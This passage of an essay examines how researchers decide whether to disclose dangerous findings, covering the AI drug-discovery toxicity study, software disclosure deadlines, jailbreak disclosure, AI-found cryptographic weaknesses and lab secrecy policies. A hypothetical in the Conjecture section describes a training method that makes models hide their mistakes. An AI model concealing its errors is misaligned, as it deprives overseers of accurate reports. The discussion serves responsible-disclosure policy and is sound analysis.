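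The memo is unusually good evidence of motive because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him. It is weaker evidence of harm. The programme began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist failed to obtain what he needed. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan in 2001. The warnings may have given al-Qaeda the idea without giving it the means. However, a warning can do harm beyond the information it contains if it prompts a determined reader to search the literature. Zawahiri had also been reading a book on the subject, and he attached a list of scientific articles and books for Atef to find.

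Urbina and colleagues faced this problem in 2022, when they published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Two of the four authors worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the team took a model designed to avoid toxic molecules and tried using it to generate them instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000, including known nerve agents and other molecules it predicted would be similarly toxic.

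The researchers made none of these molecules, so the predictions remained untested. The company's scientists had worked in drug discovery for years without seriously considering this misuse, and the researchers reasoned that others in the field had probably overlooked it too. They published a general account of the exercise without the list of molecules, which protected the data but publicised the idea. The paper received wide press coverage. Their decision is defensible if many developers of similar tools needed the warning and few would-be poisoners could act on it. Making a nerve agent requires materials, skill and a laboratory, but someone with all three might have learned something from the paper.

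Cohen was presumably trying to make people take a real danger seriously, as Urbina and colleagues were. Anyone giving such a warning can choose an audience able to act on it and leave out the claim that an attack would be easy, which is what caught al-Qaeda's interest, by Zawahiri's account.

### Why the outcomes prove little

The withheld carbon measurement comes closest of these cases to showing that discretion prevented a disaster. German scientists made the mistake that Fermi's result would have corrected, and Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Holloway describes Germany's nuclear scientists as divided, and says that when the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed for a bomb, Heisenberg named a very small sum. A better reactor material might not have made the project succeed when its leaders were not pushing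 hard for it.

It is even harder to say what would have happened if Joliot had agreed to keep quiet in 1939. Germany might have started later, but Britain would not necessarily have been delayed, because Szilard's plan would have sent the manuscripts to English laboratories. The plan would also have sent them to Copenhagen and Paris, which Germany occupied in the spring and summer of 1940. Joliot doubted that the papers could be kept from the Germans, and he could have been proved right if they had seized the copies in those cities. Nobody mentioned that risk in the cables.

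Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the bird flu or horsepox papers. This is the usual evidence that publishing them was safe, but it is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of an attack using the bird flu research would have been 0.1% without publication and that publication doubled it. The chance of getting from 2012 to 2026 without an attack would be about 99% without publication and 97% with it. Fourteen years without an attack would therefore be almost equally likely whether publication had doubled the risk or left it unchanged. Likewise, the absence of an attack does not show that Inglesby was wrong about horsepox, nor would a single attack from an unrelated source show that he was right.

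The benefits are no easier to measure. If health officials contain a future bird flu outbreak, they may have used the published mutations, or they may have relied on evidence they would have had anyway. Nobody can compare what happened with what would have happened if *Science* and *Nature* had printed the redacted papers.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because most became famous when someone published and others objected. Researchers who drop a dangerous project seldom write about it. Historians know what Szilard withheld largely because he and his colleagues kept their papers and the bomb later made those papers worth studying. A biologist who decided last year not to publish something may have prevented a catastrophe or only delayed a vaccine, and perhaps nobody else knows about the decision.

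## Measured effects: disclosing flaws in software, and why biology does otherwise

Software offers something closer to an experiment on publication than the French papers of 1939 do, since no one can test what would have happened if those papers had been withheld. Researchers report thousands of software flaws a year under different rules, companies record when they release fixes, and security firms log attacks. These records make it possible to measure how publication affects both defenders and attackers.

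### From secrecy to deadlines

Software companies have long preferred to hear about flaws in private and fix them at their own pace. In 1988, after a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet, the US government funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passed reports to the companies responsible and kept the details private. Many researchers suspected that this secrecy let companies leave flaws unfixed. From 1993, they could publish full details on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that public embarrassment made companies fix flaws and that users could not protect themselves from flaws they didn't know about. Critics replied that criminals could also read the published details.

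Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reports that Google's researchers let companies choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team adopted a 90-day deadline. When Google (2015) extended the deadline to the rest of the company, Yahoo also allowed 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120.

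### How a 90-day deadline works

On day 0, Project Zero sends the company a detailed technical description of the flaw and tells it when the details will become public. Within about a week, under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team also publishes the company's name, the affected product and the dates of the report and deadline, but nothing that would help someone find the flaw. The company has to confirm the problem, write a fix, test it and send it to users. On day 90, Project Zero publishes the details whether or not a fix exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). For example, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that it reported on 30 October 2026, so the 90 days end on 28 January 2027.

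Until November 2026, if a company fixed a flaw within Google Project Zero's 90-day deadline, users had 30 days to install the fix before the details came out. In the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, details of a flaw fixed on day 47 came out on day 77, and details of one fixed on day 83 came out on day 113. Under the new rule, both come out on day 90. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the extra 30 days no longer protect anyone, because attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its fix almost at once. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

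Google allows only seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. By Project Zero's count, it had extended its 90-day deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of processor chips and much harder to fix than flaws in a program.

A fixed rule mostly spares individual researchers from having to judge on day 90 whether publication is wise. It also stops companies from arguing for more time, which Silvanovich gives as one reason for the change. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it has no time to negotiate over each.

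### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

Companies usually meet Project Zero's deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix. It is unclear how much the deadline helped, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have fixed these flaws without it. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

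Arora, Krishnan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). They used data on flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how disclosure affected the time companies took to release a patch. Disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that keep their code private. Companies responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because they knew and trusted its staff.

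An increase of 137% makes a patch 2.37 times as likely. If a company has a 10% chance of patching a secret flaw in a given week, disclosure would raise that chance to about 24%, and the chance of a patch within ten weeks from 65% to 93%.

The study's main weakness is that disclosure was not randomly assigned. In a simple comparison of data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers made available, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, the opposite of the study's finding. This may be because finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and companies fix those first. The 29-day estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for such differences. It also comes from a period when many companies had little practice handling reports, and a company that now fixes most flaws within weeks has less room to improve.

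A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Willis describes a further delay when one company makes a component that others build into their products. The maker of a phone chip may have a fix ready long before the makers of the phones pass it on. Arora and colleagues measured when companies released patches, so their results are little help in estimating that delay.

### Whether disclosure speeds up attacks

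Mitra and Ransbotham (2012), in *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that became public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure, in which the people able to fix a flaw hear about it before everyone else. They used alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which are triggered when network traffic looks like an attempt to use a known flaw. Attacks spread faster after full disclosure, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), adds that full disclosure made attacks come earlier but did not change their total number.

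Earlier attacks can do more harm even if their number stays the same, because fewer users have installed a fix. But an alert records only an attempt, and the study does not show how many attempts succeeded or how much harm they did. Flaws that researchers choose to publish in full may also differ from the ones they report privately. And a detection system can recognise only attacks that somebody has already described, so it will miss the attackers that supporters of disclosure worry about most, who find a flaw themselves and use it quietly.

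Neither study shows whether users are safer overall. In an earlier working paper, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that disclosure brought quicker patches but also more frequent attacks. Whether the quicker patches justify the additional attacks depends on how likely it is that attackers already know about the flaw.

Suppose a company would patch a flaw in 100 days if the flaw were kept private, and in 71 days if it were published immediately. Publication would expose users to attackers for 71 days, and secrecy would expose them for 100 days, but only if attackers already knew about the flaw. If users can't protect themselves before the patch, immediate publication reduces their expected exposure only when the chance that attackers already know is above 71%.

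Google argued in 2015 that skilled attackers often know about flaws in important targets already, because they spend far more on finding them than defenders do. That may be true of a popular web browser, but it is less likely for an obscure program that nobody has tried to attack. Giving companies a deadline before publishing a flaw avoids much of the risk of alerting attackers to it. If the threat of publication makes companies hurry, users get a patch sooner and attackers learn nothing until it is ready.

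### What AI has changed

Silvanovich's strongest argument for haste is that language models also help attackers find flaws, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw while the software's maker is still working on a fix. If attackers have a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month, the risk that they find it before it is disclosed is 6% with a 90-day deadline and 2% with a 30-day deadline. If the monthly chance is 20%, the risks are 49% and 20%. These invented percentages show why a deadline that was reasonable in 2021 may now be too long.

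AI has also weakened an old defence of deadlines. Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helped attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort, and anyone who could do it could usually have found another flaw. But if a language model can quickly build an attack from a patch, it can presumably build one from a technical report. Publishing an unfixed flaw is therefore more dangerous than before, and unless companies speed up, shorter deadlines will expire with more flaws unfixed. Even with 90 days, companies missed the deadline for 298 of the 1,927 flaws. Project Zero's gradual timetable gives them just over a year to prepare for the 30-day limit.

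AI companies now use their own models to find many software flaws, and they have changed their disclosure policies too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change applies from 2027. OpenAI has a five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, based on its work with the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

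In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) objects that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. This especially concerns open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. Threatening to publish can make a large company assign more engineers, but a volunteer may have nobody to assign. OpenAI's plan suits volunteers better, while a strict deadline helps users more when their supplier would otherwise delay a fix.

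### Why biologists keep quiet

Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, found that its habits were almost the opposite of those in computer security. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) lists practices that are rewarded in computer security but too dangerous for biosecurity. Computer security researchers write detailed accounts of how they found a flaw so that others can learn to find similar ones. They also try to break new systems and, if they succeed, build demonstrations that break them faster.

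Kaufman asks readers from software to imagine a world where nobody had ever seriously attacked a computer, so computer security never developed. Software drives cars and helps perform surgery, but it has no defences, and the people who wrote it no longer work on it. The few people who could cause havoc are busy with other things. Full disclosure would be disastrous in that world because nobody would be ready to fix the flaws. He thinks biology is in a similar position. No company is responsible for repairing the human body, a remedy for one disease can take years to develop, and a general remedy may be impossible. He would prefer to work more openly, but he thinks the field's level of caution is about right.

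The essay gives one person's impressions, and Kaufman says he had worked in biosecurity for only about a year. His imagined world also supports an argument against secrecy. Its software is defenceless partly because nobody looked for flaws and reported them to the people who could have fixed them. If biologists never discuss weaknesses, governments may not pay for the vaccines and monitoring that would reduce them. This is a good reason to tell governments and vaccine developers about them, which doesn't require publishing instructions.

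Lewis and colleagues give a related reason why biology has struggled with dangerous findings. Its security measures developed around materials, such as stocks of pathogens that a laboratory can lock away, while the main danger increasingly comes from information. One of their cases is an Australian experiment, published in 2001, in which researchers looking for a way to control pest mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. They already had the result by the time they recognised its implications.

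Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend that scientists consider what hazards a project might produce before they begin it. Software researchers can usually look for flaws first and decide later what to disclose, because a company can often repair the flaws they find. Biologists may have no safe way to handle a hazardous result once it exists, so much of their discretion lies in choosing which experiments to do.

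However, biologists can't avoid hazards by refusing to look for them. In an essay for Slate, Kendall Hoyt points out that scientists must learn to grow a pathogen before developing a vaccine, just as security researchers must learn to break into a system to defend it. Companies can also fix some biosecurity weaknesses, such as the gaps that Microsoft's researchers found in DNA-screening programs, as quickly as other software flaws.

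### Five points of comparison

The fields differ in whether anyone can fix a flaw, how long a fix takes, who could exploit the flaw, how bad the worst case is, and whether someone can test a claim without causing harm. The table compares typical cases, including three kinds of finding from AI work.

| Finding | Can anyone fix it? | How fast? | Who could exploit it? | Worst case | Can someone test it safely? |
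|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually | Days to months | One skilled person, or a less skilled one with AI | Theft, or failure of essential services | Yes, on a private copy |
| Biological weakness | Sometimes, with a vaccine or drug | Often years | People with training and a laboratory | A pandemic | Often not |
| Capability insight | No | Never | Developers with enough computing power | Dangerous systems arrive before safeguards | Partly, but the test builds a stronger system |
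| Result of a test for dangerous capabilities | Partly, with safeguards | Days to weeks on a company's own servers | People with access to the model and the means to use its help | As bad as the harm the model could assist | Partly, with substitutes for the real task |
| Way around a model's safeguards | Partly | Days to weeks on a company's own servers | Almost anyone who can type | As bad as what the model would then do | Usually, with harmless requests |

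A jailbreak, or a way around a model's safeguards, is the AI finding most like a software flaw. The model's maker can respond to a report, and people can test many jailbreaks by asking for something forbidden but harmless. If the maker runs the model on its own servers, it can block the method for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install an update. Coordinated disclosure therefore suits jailbreaks well. But blocking one wording may leave similar ones working, and the same method may succeed on other companies' models, so a finder who tells only one company could leave the others exposed.

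None of this works for models that people have already downloaded. Their developer can release a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one. Waiting 90 days to publish a jailbreak for such a model does little to help the developer, who can't fix the existing copies however long the finder waits. The finder has to decide whether the public's need to know about the jailbreak justifies helping people misuse those copies.

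Results of tests for dangerous capabilities fall between software flaws and biological hazards. A company can add safeguards to a model that gives dangerous biological help, but it cannot make the underlying biology less dangerous. Testers also cannot safely check the most serious claims in full, because that would mean trying to make the weapon. They use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods, so they may overestimate or underestimate what a real attacker could achieve. A tester may therefore have to decide how widely to share an alarming result before anyone knows how serious the danger is.

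A capability insight is more like a biological weakness than a software flaw. No one can patch a better way to train models, so a disclosure deadline would only determine when everyone gets it. An insight that lets a small group train a powerful model cheaply is more dangerous to publish than one that requires a large data centre, because far more people can use it. Researchers can test a claimed insight on a small model, but a successful test makes the insight more valuable to steal.

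A new employee from computer security may have shown excellent judgement in the past and still get these cases wrong. In their old job, publishing a flaw after three months was the responsible thing to do, and they may have learned to distrust anyone who asked for longer. An employer could check for this by asking what they would do if they found a problem that nobody could fix.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

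A case in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private, tested these differences in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic published both.

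Outsiders could check the HAWK attack easily. As the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check, because it only speeds up an attack that would still take far too long to run. A computer can verify a mathematical proof of the result, but experts have to confirm that it proves the right claim.

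Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies treated them differently from the earlier ones. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

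Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and helps protect its secrets, had urged operators of national security systems to move to the new standards immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the first reactions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, older methods that protect much of the web.

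Even this much helps an adversary, who now knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look. The companies could hardly have avoided that, because thousands of organisations have to replace their own cryptography and won't undertake an expensive change without a reason. A software company, by contrast, can patch its own product before the public hears of a flaw. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. New cryptography can't protect messages already copied, so each month of delay adds to what adversaries may eventually be able to read.

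The dispute is about whether the research itself should continue. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. A Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic from October and Google from November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

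According to the same sources, the NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and whether to insist on seeing any significant finding first. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) accepts that some results need secrecy but opposes slowing research down. She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so slowing that work would leave everyone less sure of the new standards just as they come to depend on them. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one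 country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument can be judged without relying on her word.

The known facts about the discoveries support her doubt about containment. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others with similar models could too. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a Chinese lab could have comparable models by March 2027, while Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of that year. A pause that gained two or three months might still be worthwhile if companies used the time to replace old cryptography. But the same source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of research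 to the pause, while defenders want to know how serious the weaknesses are.

The argument for a pause is stronger if the main danger is theft. Shafi Goldwasser's distinction between discovering something and disclosing it depends on a lab being able to keep its discoveries secret, whereas a pause would prevent there being a discovery to steal. The strength of this argument depends on the labs' security, which outsiders know little about. It applies most strongly to a complete attack on cryptography in use and much less to testing the new standards, where finding a flaw early could prevent organisations from adopting a broken method.

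Clearances would address only part of the problem. They might exclude someone likely to sell a secret, but they would not stop hackers from copying it. They would also exclude many foreign experts American AI companies rely on, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. VandeHei reports that the labs and the government had discussed the problem privately since the summer and that it stayed secret for months. Journalists learned of the pause before the companies explained their findings, but nobody has publicly reported a leak of the methods.

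## Written norms: how AI safety and biosecurity groups decide what to share

A disclosure deadline helps when someone can use the time to fix a flaw. Nobody can patch a capability insight, so AI safety groups have written other rules for deciding who may hear about one. People in biosecurity have relied more on unwritten caution, which some of them think now does more harm than good.

### Conjecture's three classes

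Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI alignment, wrote one of the most detailed of these policies and published it partly so that others could hold the company to it. The *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as code that trains networks faster, and excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Staff must also keep quiet about Conjecture's interest in a published technique, because that interest would draw attention to it.

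Conjecture restricts information even among its staff because "trust does not scale". If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that thirty people all do so is 21%. That chance is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, and 4% if each is 90% reliable.

The policy sorts projects into three classes.

| Class | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
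| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator, to make it private |
| Private | Members of agreed groups, such as Conjecture and one other lab | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Conjecture prefers to classify whole projects rather than individual ideas, because ideas are hard to track and people forget which of a hundred small facts are secret. It discourages the private class, which limits information to "members of a group", because that boundary is vague. Making something secret is much easier than releasing it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Conjecture tries not to withdraw information that is already public, partly because doing so might draw attention to it.

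The coordinator is the chief executive, Connor Leahy, who has access to every secret and private project. He helps to classify new projects, answers questions when staff are unsure and settles disputes over who may join a list. He also judges whether a leak was deliberate. A deliberate leak means immediate dismissal, even for senior executives, while Conjecture promises leniency for most honest mistakes. If Leahy is under suspicion, his deputy takes over. This arrangement gives one person a great deal of power, but staff know whom to ask. A written list of who may know what could have settled some of the argument over what OpenAI's dismissed researchers were allowed to tell outsiders.

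### One finding under the policy

Suppose a researcher on a public project at Conjecture is studying why a model hides its mistakes. While testing an explanation, she finds a change to the training method that seems to cut training costs by a third. Conjecture wants her to assume that the finding is hazardous until someone has checked, and to raise it privately with the project lead or the coordinator. She should tell them aloud if she can, since messages leave copies.

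The coordinator and the project lead work out what the information covers, where it already exists in writing, who knows it and who should. Because the change could conceivably make AI more capable, they set up a secret project. Its access list includes only the researcher, the lead, the coordinator and a colleague who saw her first results. Her notes and code go into a folder that only those four can open, and the original project stays public.

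Two weeks later, at a social event, a researcher from another organisation describes a very similar idea. She may listen and learn how far he has got, but she may not discuss her own results, even if she never expects to meet him again. Conjecture accepts that staff will miss some opportunities of this kind because of its process.

She then wants an engineer to help test the method on a larger model. After discussing it with the lead, she tells everyone on the list so they can object. The coordinator settles any objections and can veto the engineer even if nobody else objects.

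The larger test shows that the saving disappears as models grow, so the finding is harmless after all. But all five people on the list must agree before she can share it with another alignment group, and to publish it they also need the support of the trusted outsiders. If each of the five independently has a 90% chance of recognising that the finding is safe, there is only a 59% chance that they all do. The policy deliberately favours secrecy, so some harmless findings stay secret.

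The same could happen to a finding that others need. Suppose the larger test also shows that the new method makes models hide more of their mistakes. Everything related to a secret project is secret by default, so this warning stays secret along with the method. The policy allows a whitelist, a written record of facts that everyone on the list agrees to share more widely. But someone first has to see that other groups need the warning and propose adding it.

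### Who can live with secrecy

In its notes for employees, Conjecture states that by default it would rather not employ people who have difficulty keeping secrets. It admits that it cannot select perfectly and that it cannot rely on applicants to report the weakness, because "Most people don't have a good counterfactual model of themselves."

In the notes, Conjecture also attributes leaks to circumstances. It thinks people are more likely to talk if their main work is secret, if the project is long or frightening, or if their trusted friends are not on the list. It considers giving such people some open work too, or adding a trusted friend to the list who would know only the outline of the project. It also wants access to secrets to carry no prestige, so that a junior engineer may know things that a senior one does not. These are sensible guesses from a small company that has no leak figures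 to support them. If they are right, an employer who checks discretion only at the interview will miss risks that arise later, when someone joins a lonely or frightening project.

### MIRI's decision to keep research private

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, decided to keep most of its results internal. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explains that it would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. A few months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described this as the policy for all its research.

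One reason was that nobody could predict where MIRI's ideas would lead. MIRI was doing what it called deconfusion, the attempt to think clearly about questions that people could not yet state precisely. It reasoned that its insights might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds that makes computer calculations safer but not faster. In that case, it should spread them widely. But if they resembled probability theory, which helped researchers discover modern machine learning, publishing them might speed up dangerous AI. It could take years to find out which kind they were.

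MIRI's second reason for secrecy was its effect on researchers' thinking. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might prove hazardous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The evidence is only self-reported, and retreats also remove other distractions. But the effect is plausible, and it is a benefit of secrecy separate from keeping information from people who might misuse it.

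MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little. It compared its early work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell distilled the ideas into equations. It admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with the few outside researchers who shared its interests, and considered this a real drawback.

MIRI wanted its researchers to talk freely to each other and decide later what to make public, whereas Conjecture restricts what colleagues may tell each other. Free discussion inside a closed group is better for developing half-formed ideas, but it depends on everyone in the group being trustworthy. Conjecture's restrictions can still protect information when one employee is careless, but they separate people who might have solved a problem together.

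In 2018 MIRI explicitly rejected outreach in favour of research. By the time of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, its leaders felt that their past alignment research had failed, and it was turning to policy and public communication. Secrecy had given outsiders little chance to point out dead ends during the work, and they cannot judge whether the unpublished results were dangerous, useful or neither. The failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake, however, since the problem may simply have been too hard.

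### Publishing interpretability research

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan raised the same question about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers. Understanding why a network works may help someone catch it deceiving people, but it may also help them build a better one. For example, the designers of H3, an alternative to the usual language model architecture, had already tested their ideas on a task from Anthropic's interpretability research.

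In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan argued that no single answer fits the field. They recommended that researchers publish their work widely unless it has a high potential to advance capabilities, in which case they should first show it to a few trusted people. Publication lets other researchers check results and brings newcomers into a young field, so keeping everything private would also slow safety work.

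Their proposal depends on researchers recognizing which results are risky. MIRI had doubted that anyone could do this for its own work. Judging risk is probably easier for a finding about a particular model than for a new theory of reasoning, but the person making the judgement usually wants to publish. Asking a few trusted readers first reduces that bias, as long as some of them have nothing to gain from the paper.

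### When someone else thinks it is dangerous

Any agreement to share ideas with only a few trusted people has to cover the case where a recipient doesn't believe an idea is dangerous. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that the recipient should keep the idea private anyway. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads widely, such as an insight into how to make AI more capable.

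The argument is that researchers disagree about how AI might cause a disaster, and nobody knows who is right. If everyone shares whatever seems harmless to them, someone will eventually share something dangerous. Researchers who expect this will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them. If they promise to respect each other's fears about what is dangerous to share, they can keep talking.

The post exempts anything that the recipient already knew or later discovers independently. Without this exemption, a stranger could forbid someone to mention birds by calling the topic hazardous. Under a clarification in the comments, recipients should not repeat information until the date they would have learned it without being told. If they would have found it a week later, the duty lasts a week.

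The rule is hard to follow. As the post concedes, a hint can steer someone's research towards an idea that they then believe they found alone. The date also depends on a guess about what the recipient would otherwise have discovered, and someone eager to publish can guess in their own favour.

One commenter thought this was the ordinary rule about keeping secrets. The reply was that people are more tempted to break this kind of promise, because they can tell themselves that the facts, rather than the speaker's wishes, decide whether something is dangerous. An employer could look for applicants who would keep a confidence even after failing to convince the speaker that it doesn't matter. But the rule also protects false alarms, because the people best placed to refute them may have promised not to discuss them.

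### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Passages reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

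The reported motive was mainly commercial. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind stopped some papers, including comparisons that put its Gemini models in a bad light. It also blocked some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting tides*, DeepMind replied that the changes let researchers find out early which work they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

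An embargo meant to protect profits can still slow the spread of capability insights. But an unflattering comparison is useful to customers and does little to help rivals build a better model. People who use a vulnerable system also have a strong interest in getting it fixed, which DeepMind could have served by warning the other company privately. When the same procedure covers both dangerous and embarrassing findings, a researcher who follows it perfectly may still withhold information that people need.

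The limits also affect careers. ITdaily quotes a researcher who called being unable to publish "a career killer". Szilard had the same worry in 1940, when he suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications. A lab that wants discretion from its scientists could recognise unpublished work in promotions, but this will not help the scientists much with future employers who cannot read that work.

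### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it internal measurements, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

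Anthropic used this right extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information.

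Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The public part of the case relies heavily on a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks were, that figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9.

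Readers lost the most here. A speed-up of 1.1 would hardly matter and one of 2.9 would be alarming, but readers cannot tell from the benchmark scores alone which is closer to the truth. METR had more evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal", in its own words. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, readers also lost the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which matters to anyone deciding how urgently governments should act.

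An outside evaluator can correct a company's public statements without publishing the evidence. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

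On 27 November, the British Parliament's business committee wrote to Anthropic about the report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of operations in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the full version or the missing information. She said the material was highly commercially sensitive and likely to help other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

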